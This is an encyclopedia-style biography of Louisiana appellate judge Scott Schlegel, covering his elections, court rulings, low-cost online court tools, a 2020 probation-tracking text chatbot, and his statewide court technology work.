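# Judge Scott Schlegel: his career in the Louisiana courts and his path from court technology to generative AI

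## Education, legal practice and elections

Scott U. Schlegel is a judge of the Louisiana Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal, a state court in Gretna, across the Mississippi River from New Orleans. Before that he spent ten years as a trial judge in Jefferson Parish (Louisiana calls its counties parishes). People outside the state know him mostly for running much of his trial court online with ordinary commercial software, and for his current writing and speaking about how judges should use generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT that writes text in answer to a request. He worked at a law firm and then in the district attorney's office before running for judge, a fairly ordinary path for an elected judge that showed little sign of his later work with technology.

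### Louisiana's courts and judicial elections

Louisiana has three main levels of court. Trials take place in the district courts. Jackson's *Act No. 457* (2012), a state law on judicial districts, provides for forty-two districts, and Jefferson Parish alone makes up the 24th. Its general trial court, the 24th Judicial District Court, hears civil, criminal and domestic cases. Each of its judges holds a lettered seat called a division, and Schlegel held Division D. A party who loses in a district court can appeal to one of five circuit courts, which have 53 judges in total. The Louisiana Supreme Court is the highest level and has seven justices from seven districts.

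The legislature created the Fifth Circuit in 1981, according to the page *Louisiana Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal* in Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. The court has eight judges and covers Jefferson, St. Charles, St. James and St. John the Baptist parishes. Its name causes confusion because a federal court, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, sits a few miles away in New Orleans. The federal court hears appeals from federal trial courts in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, and is the one national newspapers call "the Fifth Circuit". Presidents appoint its judges for life. Schlegel's court is a state court whose judges stand for election every ten years, and the Louisiana Supreme Court can review its decisions.

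Candidates for Louisiana judgeships run under party labels, but the elections Schlegel entered had no separate party primaries. The state used a majority-vote primary, in which candidates from all parties compete in one first round and anyone who gets more than half the vote wins the office. If nobody does, the top two go to a second round, even if both belong to the same party. If only one candidate files, the state cancels the vote and that candidate wins without appearing on a ballot. From 2026, candidates for the state Supreme Court instead run in closed party primaries, as Ballotpedia's *Louisiana Supreme Court elections* explains.

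### Finance, products liability and prosecution

Schlegel earned a bachelor's degree in finance from Louisiana State University in 1999 and a law degree from Loyola University in New Orleans in 2004 (dates from Ballotpedia's *Scott Schlegel*). The Madison Journal, a Louisiana newspaper, reported in a profile that he started a career in financial services between the two degrees. He graduated from Loyola with honours and was president of its Student Bar Association, according to the Louisiana Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal's biography.

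From 2004 to 2007, Schlegel practiced civil law at the firm McGlinchey Stafford, with an emphasis on products liability, the law on who pays when a product injures someone. He then became a prosecutor at the District Attorney's Office in Jefferson Parish, where he would later preside as a judge. He worked in the office's family violence unit in 2007 and 2008 and in its felony trials division from 2009 to 2012.

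### The elections of 2013, 2014 and 2019

Division D was an open seat in 2013. Ballotpedia cites a local news report of Schlegel's candidacy from January 10 of that year. Four candidates ran, all Republicans. Ballotpedia's *Louisiana judicial elections, 2013* records 36.1% for Schlegel in the April 6 primary, 27.6% for Hilary Landry, 24.3% for John Sudderth and 12.0% for Lorraine Perkins McInnis. Schlegel won the May 4 runoff against Landry by 66.8% to 33.2%. His share had grown by more than thirty points since the primary, and hers by less than six. Unless turnout changed a great deal, most people who had voted for the two eliminated candidates switched to Schlegel.

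He was up for election again eighteen months later, probably because the 2013 election only filled the rest of an existing term. He ran unopposed in 2014 and kept the seat without appearing on the ballot. Louisiana district judges serve six-year terms, so that term would have ended in 2020. Ballotpedia has no entry for him that year, but he stayed on the trial court until 2023, so he presumably won another term.

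In 2019 Schlegel ran for the Louisiana Supreme Court's 1st District seat, which was open because President Trump had appointed Justice Greg Guidry to the federal trial court in New Orleans. Ballotpedia (2019) reported that three Republicans had declared by early July: Schlegel, Judge Will Crain of the First Circuit Court of Appeal, and Richard Ducote, a lawyer in private practice who had lost to Guidry the year before. Hans Liljeberg, a judge on the Fifth Circuit, also entered the race. Schlegel, the only trial judge running, lost to both appeals judges.

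The primary on October 12 went as follows:

| Candidate | Position at the time | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Crain | Appeals judge, First Circuit | 73,534 | 38.6% |
| Hans Liljeberg | Appeals judge, Fifth Circuit | 61,859 | 32.5% |
| Scott Schlegel | Trial judge, 24th District | 33,242 | 17.5% |
| Richard Ducote | Lawyer in private practice | 21,810 | 11.5% |

Schlegel missed the runoff by 28,617 votes. He and Liljeberg, who had also been a judge of the 24th District before his promotion, together won almost half of the primary vote. Crain had been a trial judge in St. Tammany and Washington Parishes. The results of the November 16 runoff don't fit well with the idea that Schlegel and Liljeberg had split a Jefferson Parish vote. With Schlegel and Ducote gone, Crain gained 53,677 votes and Liljeberg only 33,016, and Crain won by 57.3% to 42.7%. More people voted in the runoff,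 so these gains aren't simply transfers. Crain has since followed Guidry to the same federal court, where Guidry administered his oath on December 22, 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *William J. Crain Sworn in as U.S. District Judge* (2026).

### The appeals court seat in 2023

Schlegel reached the appeals court through a vacancy left by Liljeberg, one of his 2019 opponents. Liljeberg had won another ten-year term on the Fifth Circuit, unopposed, in November 2022. He resigned on February 28, 2023 to run for the Jefferson Parish Council, according to Ballotpedia's *Hans J. Liljeberg*. Almost all of his new term remained.

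R.S. 18:621, which FindLaw publishes in full, sets out how such a vacancy is filled. The Supreme Court must tell the governor of the vacancy within twenty-four hours of learning about it. If more than twelve months of the term remain, the governor has ten days to issue a proclamation ordering a special election and setting the primary date, the general election date and the candidate filing period. The governor must use the date of a gubernatorial or congressional election if one is available in time. This helps explain why a seat that became vacant in February had a primary date in October.

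Governor John Bel Edwards called the election for Liljeberg's seat in Proclamation Number 38 JBE 2023, which Ballotpedia's *Louisiana intermediate appellate court elections, 2023* cites. Robert Chaisson, a second judge of the same court, also resigned that year. The Louisiana Governor's Office's *Proclamation Number 126 JBE 2023* (2023), issued for his seat, follows the statute closely. It identifies the departing judge and the date of the vacancy, then cites the twelve-month rule as the reason for an election.

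The state set the primary for October 14 and the general election for November 18. Schlegel was the only person to file for Liljeberg's seat, so he won it without either vote being held. Legally, this is an election like any other. Candidates must meet the qualifications for the office, which for an appeals judge include ten years as a licensed lawyer and a year's residence in the district, and must file during a period open to any qualified rival. But nobody has ever cast a vote for Schlegel as an appeals judge. Five of the court's eight seats came up in 2022, and each also drew only one candidate, as did Chaisson's seat in 2023.

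Because Schlegel won a special election, he is serving only the rest of the ten-year term Liljeberg had won, which ends on December 31, 2032.

The court's biography gives August 21, 2023 as the date Schlegel took office, while Ballotpedia gives January 1, 2024. The court's date is right, because he was already deciding cases there in 2023. On August 28 he was one of five judges who decided an election dispute, *Karen Dickerson Versus Derrick Shepherd and Jon Gegenheimer* (2023), in which Judge Fredericka Wicker wrote the opinion. By November 29 he was writing for the court himself, in *Charles Danna Versus Alexander Chestnut and State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company* (2023).

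The August date is plausible even though it falls nearly eight weeks before the primary, because only one candidate had filed by the deadline and the seat had been vacant since February. Ballotpedia lists January 1, 2024, as the starting date for both new judges, and may have taken it from the other seat. Chaisson held that seat until December 31, 2023, so his successor, Timothy Marcel, could not begin before January 1.

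Sources also differ on how Schlegel joined the court. In a biography by The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, he "was appointed" in 2023. The court's own biography and a later one from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal association, use "elected", which is correct. The difference matters because Louisiana's Supreme Court can appoint a temporary judge to a vacant seat, but the state constitution bars that appointee from running for it, so Schlegel could not have been a candidate if he had been the interim appointee.

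### From the trial bench to the appeals court

A trial judge works alone, in front of the people in the case, and often has to rule on the spot. In October 2021, for example, a man charged with second-degree murder pleaded guilty to manslaughter before Schlegel, who sentenced him to 40 years in prison the same day, according to the Jefferson Parish District Attorney's Office. A trial judge also manages a daily docket of pleas, motions, hearings and trials, and decides when people must appear and how long they wait.

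An appeals judge does very little of this. He sits on a panel, usually of three, and needs at least one colleague to agree with him to decide a case. The judges read the trial court record, which includes transcripts, exhibits and filings, and the lawyers' written arguments, but they hear no witnesses. Some cases also get an oral argument, but the Louisiana Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal's docket for May 2025 includes others that went to a panel without one. The panel issues a written opinion explaining its decision, and a judge who agrees with the result for different reasons can add his own opinion.

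In the election dispute from Schlegel's first week, a voter challenged Derrick Shepherd's right to run for the Jefferson Parish Council, arguing that he lived in Mississippi. The trial judge disqualified Shepherd after hearing him testify on August 21, the day Schlegel took office. A week later all five appeals judges voted to reverse. Wicker's opinion accepted that the trial judge had grounds to find Shepherd's testimony unreliable, but held that his driver's licences, tax returns and notarised declaration of domicile were enough on their own to keep him on the ballot, since Louisiana law resolves doubts in a candidate's favour. Judge Stephen Windhorst agreed and wrote separately about the wording of a loan document.

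In December 2022, as a trial judge, Schlegel dismissed a casino from a lawsuit by a customer whose purse was snatched in its parking lot. He granted summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that is proper only when the parties have no real dispute about the facts that matter. He found that the casino had taken on a duty to protect its customers and that a theft of this kind was foreseeable, but that the customer had no evidence that the casino had been negligent that night.

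The appeals court decided the case a year later, when Schlegel was already one of its judges, though not on the panel. In *Gwendolyn Adams Versus Nathaniel Rose and Pinnacle Entertainment, Inc* (2023), Wicker and two other judges reviewed the question de novo, without deferring to his ruling. They agreed with him about the duty, about foreseeability, and about excluding a sheriff's office log that the customer had offered as evidence. But the casino's written policy called for continuous patrols of the parking lot, the customer had testified that she saw none, and no witness could establish that anyone had been assigned to patrol that evening. The panel considered this a factual dispute, so it reversed his ruling and sent the case back to the trial court.

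## The online court in Jefferson Parish, 2013 to 2023

As a trial judge, Schlegel mostly changed administrative matters, such as how lawyers got hearing dates or how the court learned that someone on probation had failed a drug test. After his election in 2013, he added ordinary commercial software one piece at a time. When the courthouse closed in March 2020, he already had most of what he needed to hold court online.

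### Calendars, video conferences and electronic signatures

Schlegel began with the scheduling of civil hearings. His minute clerk, the official who records what happens in the courtroom, wrote the hearing dates in a big red book. To get a date, lawyers had to phone the clerk and hope for a call back, or send a messenger. Schlegel also had to ask for the book to find out which cases were coming up. Around 2014 he replaced it with an online calendar that cost $150 a year, as he told the podcast hosts Smith and Sanders (2026) in *AI in the Judiciary*.

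With the new system, a lawyer found a free date, called the opposing lawyer to check that it worked, and booked it. The software then sent text and email reminders with a video call link. The system was meant to reduce requests for continuances, or postponements. Court Technology Bulletin's *Using Low/No-Code Tech to Improve Workflows at eCourts 2022 Conference* (2022) quotes Schlegel's complaint that lawyers file many of these requests only because nobody called the other side first. The reminders also prompted lawyers to talk again shortly before a hearing, and they sometimes settled a small dispute over evidence without him. In Lawline's *How Judge Schlegel is Improving the Justice System*, he loosely estimates that half his docket falls away like this "half the time".

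The video links were for pretrial conferences, short meetings in which the judge asks lawyers how far they have got in preparing a case. Some lawyers had been driving two hours to attend one. Schlegel required lawyers to wear court dress on video for the first conference. After that, they could book a 15-minute phone call with him between 7 and 9 a.m. The legal journalist Bob Ambrogi wrote in April 2020 that Schlegel had been holding "hearings" on Zoom before the pandemic, but Schlegel told Smith and Sanders that he typically used video for conferences, which the rules of procedure already allowed, and not for arguments on motions.

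He later adapted the calendar for criminal cases. The court set the date, but defendants could choose to come at nine, ten or eleven. Most courts tell everyone to come at nine, so with 80 to 100 cases on a docket, many people wait for hours after taking a bus or arranging childcare. Defendants entered their contact details on a computer at the court and got reminders that included the public defenders' phone numbers. Missing a court date can lead to a warrant and then to jail, and Schlegel thought 10 or 15 people on a docket might simply have forgotten to come.

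When Schlegel became a judge, Louisiana's statute on electronic transactions excluded most court orders and official court documents, so signing them electronically required a change in the law. He and the local clerk of court successfully lobbied for that change, according to Lyle Moran's profile of him in the ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine. Moran doesn't name the law, but it is almost certainly the Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 606*, which took effect on August 1, 2014. It lets judges sign orders, notices and judgments electronically if their court has a rule on the method and on how to verify signatures. Seven years later many courts still had no such rule, according to the Louisiana Association of Business and Industry's *Accessibility Through Technology* (2021). Another law in 2021 dropped the requirement that district judges be "in chambers" when they sign,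 letting them sign from anywhere.

### The Reentry Court and Swift and Certain Probation

Schlegel also chaired the committee for the parish's specialty treatment courts, which supervise offenders on probation while they get treatment for problems such as addiction. He volunteered as the judge of two related programmes, according to *Jefferson Parish Pulse*, a publication of JEDCO, the parish's economic development agency.

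One was the Reentry Court, which begins in prison. Judges Arthur Hunter and Laurie White started the model in New Orleans in 2010, and the judges of the 24th District voted to adopt it in late 2014, according to the 24th Judicial District Court's *A Unique Criminal Justice Program*. It is for people sentenced to ten years or less for offences that are neither violent nor sexual. Men spend at least two years in the state penitentiary at Angola, and women spend at least two years in a separate prison. They learn a trade such as welding or plumbing, and prisoners serving life sentences mentor them. They can then ask the judge to release them. When Schlegel agreed, he put them on probation for five years, with weekly drug tests, Wednesday morning meetings with him, regular counselling, and a volunteer mentor who had committed to at least two years, according to Peter Finney, a columnist for a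 Catholic newspaper in New Orleans.

The other programme, Swift and Certain Probation, supervises people at high risk of reoffending. The Louisiana Legislature's *Act 676 (HB 1052)* (2016) authorised it as a pilot. It copies HOPE, a programme from Hawaii. *Replicating HOPE*, from NIJ, the research arm of the US Justice Department, describes a hearing at the start of HOPE probation where a judge warns people that every violation will have consequences. The punishment comes quickly and is usually short, typically a few days in jail. On ordinary probation, officials may overlook several violations before a judge imposes a long prison term. In the Jefferson version, people also attend monthly court hearings and earn points towards finishing probation, according to another 24th Judicial District Court page, *A Unique Criminal Justice Program*.

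This only works if the judge hears about violations quickly. Schlegel told the legal podcast Lawyerist in 2022 that courts often learned of a violation only after a new crime. He put the eight agencies involved, including the probation office, the sheriff and the public defender, on a shared messaging platform such as Slack. He said he could then order someone's arrest and have them in front of him within 48 hours.

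Researchers studied Swift and Certain more closely than anything else Schlegel ran. *Swift and certain probation* (Frailing, Kennedy and colleagues, 2020) reports on two years of observation and finds that the program followed many, but not all, parts of the HOPE model. *Therapeutic Jurisprudence in Swift and Certain Probation* (Frailing, Alfonso and Taylor, 2020) draws on observations of hearings and a survey of participants. The judge often praised participants, which seemed to be an important reason they thought well of him and considered the process fair.

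Frailing, Rapp and Taylor concluded in *Swift and Certain Probation as a HOPE-Like Model* (2023) that the programme appeared to be meeting five of its seven goals, including less drug use and fewer new crimes, while the other two proved harder to meet. This is encouraging, but the study describes one programme's first two years and doesn't establish how the same people would have done on ordinary probation. The researchers also had a working relationship with Schlegel, who wrote a conference paper about the Reentry Court with Frailing and Taylor.

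Schlegel told Finney that he had saved the state $180,000 in a year with 48 people, or $3,750 each. Right on Crime, a conservative group that campaigns for criminal justice reform, reports his estimate that supervision in the Reentry Court would cost about $10 a day, compared with $25 for prison. At those rates, saving $3,750 per person would mean that each would otherwise have spent about 250 days in prison. That is plausible for people at high risk, but there is no saving for anyone who would have stayed out of prison anyway.

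The court's page on the Reentry Court gives no reoffending rates. In a neighbouring district, the 22nd Judicial District Court's *Re-Entry Court* lists rates of 2.9% after one year and 12% after two, in data up to the end of 2017.

### The spring of 2020

The 24th District closed its courthouse in mid-March 2020. On April 1 it extended the closure to May 4 and told people with criminal cases in that period to come in by June 1 for a new date, according to Jefferson Parish's *24th Judicial District Court Closure Extended to May 4th* (2020).

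For people in jail awaiting trial, such a delay meant more time in a place where the virus could spread easily. Many asked for a lower bond, the security a defendant posts to be released before trial. When a request arrived, Schlegel's criminal clerk immediately told the prosecutors, defenders and other officials involved. Schlegel then asked them on Slack whether they could attend a hearing that day or the next, and held it by video. According to Moran, Schlegel credited the speed to everyone already being on the same platform.

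Probationers in the treatment courts could no longer check in with staff in person. A law school professor who knew Schlegel asked for help on Twitter on March 22. Tom Martin, the founder of the chatbot company LawDroid, answered, and had a prototype within a day of first speaking to Schlegel. Martin (2020) describes the project, which he did for free, in *How We Rapidly Iterated a Chatbot to Track Probationers During the Pandemic*. The chatbot worked entirely by text message, so that people didn't need internet access. Once a week it contacted 580 probationers, in five groups with their own scripts. It asked them "Are you ok?", according to CJTEC's *Chatbots in the Criminal Justice System*, a guide for criminal justice agencies. Anyone who answered no got a number to call, and the software alerted their probation officer. It also prompted staff to follow up with people who didn't answer.

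In the first launch, on April 6, invalid phone numbers kept the system from reaching some people, others got the same text more than once, and "not okay" replies didn't trigger the intended response. The last fault was the most serious because the chatbot's purpose was to handle those replies. Martin and his developer fixed these problems in a week, and the second launch, on April 13, reached every number on the list except an invalid one, which the software flagged. Two days later, a court administrator told Martin that staff had been able to follow up with people who reported trouble. The chatbot followed fixed rules and couldn't hold a conversation as today's AI systems can.

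Schlegel had also been building a website, courtonline.us, when the courthouse closed, and he launched it within a week. It linked to the court's video hearings, forms, and information for people without a lawyer. He later added onlinejudge.us for the civil cases in his own division. Reeves describes in *The "Online Judge" Debuts in Louisiana* how lawyers could book a hearing there, sign in, and wait in a virtual waiting room until the judge called their case. They could also join a Slack channel with Schlegel and the opposing lawyers, where everyone could post messages about a case at any hour.

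A 2021 law, Act 409, set up a pilot in the 24th District for handling early civil matters online if they needed no witness testimony. The pilot allowed written arguments in place of a hearing. In 2022, Schlegel told Lawyerist that he was trying the Slack channel in three cases and that two had settled. Three cases are too few to show whether the channel contributed to the settlements.

### A guilty plea from start to finish

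Before the pandemic, deputies took jailed defendants to the courthouse to enter plea deals, although Louisiana law already allowed some pleas by video. The Louisiana Court of Appeal (2021) summarised the conditions: the charge must be a felony that doesn't carry the death penalty, the judge and the district attorney must consent, and the court must have a local rule that provides for video pleas. The defendant and any lawyer representing him must also sign a waiver, according to Justia's *2017 Louisiana Laws* (2017).

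The man first fills in the online plea form. Schlegel developed the form with Dorna Moini, the head of Documate, a company whose software turns a user's answers into a finished legal document. The court then sets up a video hearing. The man can talk to his lawyer in a breakout room, a part of the video call that the judge and prosecutor can't hear.

The judge then questions the defendant. A guilty plea is valid only if the defendant makes it freely and understands the charge and the rights he is giving up, including the right to a trial. He can state this on the form, but the judge must decide whether it is true and can refuse the plea if he has doubts. If the judge accepts the plea, the defendant is convicted.

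Schlegel added an identity check for defendants at home. A website gave the defendant a random code to enter in Louisiana's digital driver's licence app, which then confirmed the defendant's identity to the court. Schlegel told Lawline he wasn't comfortable ordering someone's arrest for missing court unless he knew he had told the right person to come back.

The software prepared the document, carried the call and could confirm a name. A plea still required the lawyer's advice, the prosecutor's consent and the judge's decision to accept it. Other courts were also taking pleas by video. The Lens' *Plea deals resume via video feed at New Orleans criminal court* (2020) reported that the New Orleans criminal court accepted its first four on May 8.

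### Objections to remote criminal hearings

Paul Fleming, deputy head of the parish's public defender office, had never used Zoom before March 2020 and told Moran he had been "very reluctant". He changed his mind after appearing before Schlegel and other local judges by video, and said he could help his clients more effectively than defenders in parts of Louisiana where courts used less technology.

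His approval matters because defenders have good reason to distrust remote hearings. But at the time, the alternative was often no hearing. The New Orleans juvenile court held none from March 19 until an appeals judge ordered it to start virtual ones on April 23, according to the news site JJIE, and defenders there could do little for children in detention except file motions. Fleming's experience is good evidence that video was better than no hearing, but weaker evidence on whether it is as good as a courtroom.

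A common worry about online hearings is access to counsel. A lawyer sitting beside a client can see that he is confused and whisper an explanation, which is much harder when one is in jail and the other is at home. Schlegel's answer was the breakout room, and Louisiana law also entitles a defendant to a confidential talk with his lawyer on request. Both help a defendant who knows he needs to ask something, but one who has misunderstood the deal may not realize that he needs to ask.

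Remote hearings may also add to the pressure to plead guilty. People in jail sometimes plead because it gets them home sooner, and an online form and a short video call make this quicker. Schlegel's bond process partly relieved this pressure, since a defendant who might get out by the next day has less reason to plead. The judge's questions are a weaker protection, because a defendant who badly wants to leave jail will say he is pleading freely.

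Other defendants have no suitable device or connection. The 24th Judicial District Court's *Instructions for Criminal Defendants Only* require a working camera and microphone, and direct people with poor internet to the free WiFi at the parish library. They also warn that anyone who signs in late or leaves early may be arrested, which is harsh for somebody whose phone battery has died. Schlegel told Smith and Sanders about a later law that works better. It lets people choose to attend by video, and the judge must agree unless there is good cause to refuse, so a defendant without a reliable phone can just come to court.

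The public also had less access to hearings, at least at first. The Marshall Project's *The Judge Will See You on Zoom* (2020) reported that New Orleans judges wanted to make sure video hearings worked before arranging for outsiders to watch. Courtonline.us offered links to hearings in Jefferson Parish, which made public access easier to provide there.

Schlegel partly agrees with people who fear that a video call lacks the seriousness of a courtroom. He wants jury trials and hearings that could decide a whole case to take place in person. As a prosecutor, he preferred to hand jurors a printed photograph in a murder case rather than show it on a screen. But he thinks most court business is more routine, and said in ABA Journal's *Where is courtroom technology heading?* (2024) that 90% of it could happen virtually.

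### Evidence on time saved and outcomes

Nobody seems to have published figures on how much time Schlegel's systems saved, how many continuances they prevented, or whether fewer defendants missed court. When Smith and Sanders asked him about missed court dates, he said the improvement was obvious but gave no number. He also told them that lawyers liked the calendar but that he had never done a survey. Schlegel's *Modernizing Criminal Courts* relies on studies in general for the claim that reminders improve attendance, and includes no data from his own courtroom.

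A comparison should have been fairly easy. Courts routinely record continuances and warrants for missed hearings, so someone could have compared Division D before and after each change, or with other divisions of the same court. The chatbot's spreadsheet would also have shown how many people answered each week and how many asked for help.

Schlegel says that most of his changes have lasted since he left in 2023, and that the reminders for criminal cases are now part of the court's case management system. The plea form has also lasted, but it may not have spread to many other divisions. The 24th Judicial District Court's *Orders & Forms* page lists it under Division D, where Judge Jacqueline Maloney now sits, while Divisions A, B and C list only referral forms for treatment, reentry and diversion programmes.

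## Statewide technology work and national reputation

Schlegel's methods could spread to other Louisiana trial courts only through committees that made recommendations and judges who chose to follow them, because the state has no unified court system. Each district court has its own mix of state money, local taxes, fines and fees, and each parish elects its own clerk of court, who controls the official record. As Schlegel explained to Lawyerist in 2022, the Supreme Court doesn't tell district courts which software to use or give them a budget for it.

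### The Technology Commission

In September 2020, six months after the courthouses closed, the Louisiana Supreme Court created a permanent Technology Commission and made Schlegel its chair. BIZ Magazine published the court's announcement. The Commission was to identify what technology the courts needed, set goals, develop best practices and suggest changes to court rules. The Supreme Court would decide whether to adopt its recommendations.

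The 15 initial members were all judges and had two-year terms. Seven came from district courts, two from the Supreme Court, two from appeals courts and four from juvenile, family and city courts. One of the justices was Will Crain, who had beaten Schlegel in the 2019 election. Schlegel was a natural choice as chair because he already led the technology committee of the Louisiana District Judges Association and had just won an American Legal Technology Award for his use of technology in court.

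Some of the early work was very basic. The Commission tried to make sure that any district or appeals court, or its clerk, could use federal pandemic money to get a computer, according to LABI, the business lobby that reviewed the state's court technology in 2021. It also recommended that all courts have similar websites and that the state try online dispute resolution.

The second recommendation led to the 2021 pilot law for online civil motions in Schlegel's court. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Twenty-Fourth Judicial District; Online Judge Pilot Program*, a judge could order the parties to take part and could limit the length of their written arguments. Parties had ten days to ask to opt out. Messages about a hearing became part of the court record. The law expired on August 1, 2025. The three cases that Schlegel mentioned in 2022 seem to be the only ones anyone has reported from the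 pilot.

By late 2024 the Commission had also helped courts recover from disasters, trained judges, developed guidelines for remote hearings and supported legislation on them. It was finishing a manual on generative AI. KEDM's *Louisiana Supreme Court appoints new Technology Commission members* (2024), a short item from a Louisiana public radio station, lists this work but gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how many courts benefited.

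Schlegel had left by then, after four years as chair. His successor, John Michael Guidry, began a two-year term on September 10, 2024. (He isn't the Justice Guidry whose seat Schlegel ran for in 2019.) The Louisiana Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal's biography of Schlegel still lists him as chair.

He still has a statewide role in technology. KEDM's *Louisiana earns national recognition for modernizing criminal justice data sharing* (2026) identifies him as chair of the policy board for the Integrated Criminal Justice Information System, a Supreme Court-led project to help criminal justice agencies share information.

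### Electronic filing and the clerks of court

Schlegel was also president of the Louisiana District Judges Association by the time he won a national award in 2021, and Legal Talk Network (2022) still listed him as president in October 2022. He joined the appeals court in August 2023 and had stepped down as president by the time the court wrote his biography.

Neither post gave him any power over the clerks, who decide how lawyers file documents. In 2021 most Louisiana courts still required lawyers to file in person or by fax. Jefferson Parish had accepted electronic filings since 2004, but its system didn't work with any other district's. Some parishes in the same district used different systems, so a lawyer who worked in more than one parish might need several subscriptions. One system in St. Landry Parish cost $125 per computer plus a monthly fee of $50 to $300, which rose with the customer's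 distance from the parish seat.

Louisiana's *Senate Resolution No. 202* (2021) set up a task force to study statewide standards for electronic filing and recordkeeping. Five of its twenty seats were for clerks, and the chair of the Technology Commission and the president of the District Judges Association each got one for themselves or a designee. Thomas M. Hayes III chaired the task force, and Schlegel chaired a subcommittee. The task force's report was due by February 2022, but the Senate later extended the deadline to October 31.

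The task force's *Agenda* (2022) for a meeting that April includes a recommendation that clerks have uniform electronic filing by January 1, 2025. It also includes a proposal to give judges a say in the clerks' technology authority by letting the Supreme Court and the District Judges Association each appoint a board member.

The uniform system still did not exist eight months before the target date. The Louisiana State Law Institute's *Report in Response to Senate Resolution No. 43* (2024) explained that many clerks pay for their own offices and saw the cost of standardisation as a major barrier. The Institute, which drafts law reforms for the legislature, proposed a bill that mostly settled who must keep the original of a document once an electronic copy exists. The bill put off rules on permanent storage and destruction of records until the clerks had adopted a common system. This was the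 second attempt to stall over much the same problem, as an earlier task force had concluded before the 2017 legislative session that a single statewide system would be ideal.

### Uniform websites for the district courts

Websites were easier because a court could set one up without the clerk's help. LABI reported in October 2021 that 27 of the 42 district courts had no website, but its footnote lists only 15. The two numbers add up to 42, so LABI may have swapped them. Either way, many people with a court date had no official page with forms or the judge's phone number.

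Schlegel planned to build one site and copy it for each court. Each court filled in a form with its contact details and sent its documents, and he put them into the same layout. Judges got their own pages, where they could post rules and video links. A central address, geauxtocourt.com (a Louisiana French spelling of "go to court"), led to all the finished sites. Lawyers could find the same information in the same place wherever they had a case.

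The sites were also meant to offer online calendars like the one Schlegel used in Division D, but he let each judge decide whether to use one. He probably had to, since he could not require it. A court could therefore get a new website without changing how it scheduled cases.

In 2021, for example, LABI listed the Eighth Judicial District Court, in Winn Parish, among the courts without a website. The court now has one, with a button for joining hearings by video. But to get a hearing date, a lawyer must still file a motion with the clerk, who takes it to the judge, who picks the time. To cancel, the lawyer faxes a letter to the judge and the clerk, then phones to confirm it arrived. The site explains this old procedure clearly, but Schlegel's calendar had replaced most of it.

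Schlegel had overseen more than a dozen court websites by the time of his 2021 award and about 16 by July 2022, or 38% of the district courts. No later count seems to be public, and the 2024 list of the Commission's achievements mentions "rebuilding websites" without giving a number. Some of the wording has spread between courts. The Orleans Civil District Court gives almost the same directions for attending online as the 24th Judicial District Court's *Instructions for Attending Court Online*, and the 14th Judicial District Court has a close variant. The shared wording may come from the Commission's template, or the courts may have copied each other.

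### Modernising a court for under $1,000 a year

In 2022 Schlegel told Court Technology Bulletin that courts anywhere in the United States could "change the whole justice system" for less than $1,000 a year. He made a more modest claim in Government Technology's *For Courts, Tech Isn't Just a Tool, It's a Message*, saying that any judge or court administrator could "improve" the system for that amount.

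Schlegel's prices support the smaller claim. He told Lawyerist that a website cost $200 a year, and his post *A simple $300 website can improve the justice system overnight* put it at $300. His calendar cost $150. A single judge could buy both and have at least $550 left for video calls, messaging and forms. When Lawyerist asked what a court should do first, he recommended a website with a calendar and fillable forms, which fits within the budget.

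The sum leaves little room for other purchases in a larger court. If each judge needs a separate calendar subscription, five subscriptions would cost $750, and the website would bring the total to between $950 and $1,050.

These costs don't include labour. Schlegel wrote that he learned to use the website software in a few hours and spent a couple of weeks collecting information from his colleagues. Somebody must also set up the calendar, decide how many reminders to send, and fix failures during hearings. Schlegel did much of this himself. He knew that other judges might struggle, and conceded in another post that most courts lack the money and IT staff they need and that the "learning curve is steep". A court without an enthusiast to do this work would have to pay someone or take an employee away from other work.

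Security is another drawback. On a panel covered by Government Technology, Chad Cornelius, the chief information officer of Nebraska's courts, argued that a collection of disconnected commercial products creates security risks and that courts should buy systems for the whole organisation instead. Schlegel accepted that courts shouldn't rely on free versions, and he looked for products vetted by FedRAMP, the federal government's security programme for cloud services. Vetting helps a court choose safe products, but a court that uses five of them still has five sets of accounts to manage and five places where confidential information might end up.

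Courts must also keep records and answer public records requests, and many ordinary products aren't designed to do either. Kentucky's official court record is an audiovisual recording. The state found that commercial video software didn't connect to its recording system, so its courts had to meet with three technology companies to design a solution.

Schlegel had linked the clerk's case system to his online calendar, so that setting a date in one also set it in the other, but he told Lawyerist "you can't scale that". He described his tools as a layer on top of the expensive filing systems, servers and computers that courts already had, many of them bought or upgraded during the pandemic. The $1,000 therefore covers only his tools, for a court that has already paid for the rest.

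The state has since recognised the cost of other court technology. The Louisiana Legislature's *Court Modernization and Technology Fund* (2023) gives priority to courts that fall below minimum standards for hardware and software, cybersecurity, and case management. Schlegel covers similar needs in *Building Justice*, where he imagines spending $5 million on standard "kits" for courts and says even this wouldn't be enough to overhaul the whole system. That is hard to reconcile with the slogan about changing the whole system for $1,000 a year. The slogan was useful for persuading a judge who thought a website was unaffordable, but it was a bad estimate of what a jurisdiction needs.

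### The "most advanced" court

The best-known description of Schlegel's work comes from April 2020, when Ambrogi introduced a podcast interview with him. Ambrogi wrote that Schlegel managed what "may be one of the most advanced courts in the country" for online justice. Ambrogi has covered legal technology for years, so his opinion deserves some weight. But he was introducing a guest, he hedged the claim, and he didn't compare the court with any others.

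The line appears in most of Schlegel's biographies, usually credited to an unnamed "leading legal tech journalist". Ambrogi wrote it about a court in the first weeks of the pandemic, but the appeals court and The Sedona Conference apply it to Schlegel's whole decade as a trial judge. The Federalist Society also includes the words "designed and managed" in the quotation, though Ambrogi didn't write them. Legal Talk Network used the line in 2022 without crediting anyone.

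When the same praise appears on four websites, the organisations probably used text from Schlegel or his office rather than looking into it themselves. The Federalist Society says that it usually gets biographies directly from the people they describe and doesn't edit them.

### The Rehnquist Award and other honours

Schlegel's most important honour is the 2021 William H. Rehnquist Award for Judicial Excellence. The National Center for State Courts gives the award to one state judge a year, and he was the first from Louisiana to win it. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Amy Coney Barrett of the US Supreme Court sent recorded messages for the ceremony in New Orleans, according to KEDM.

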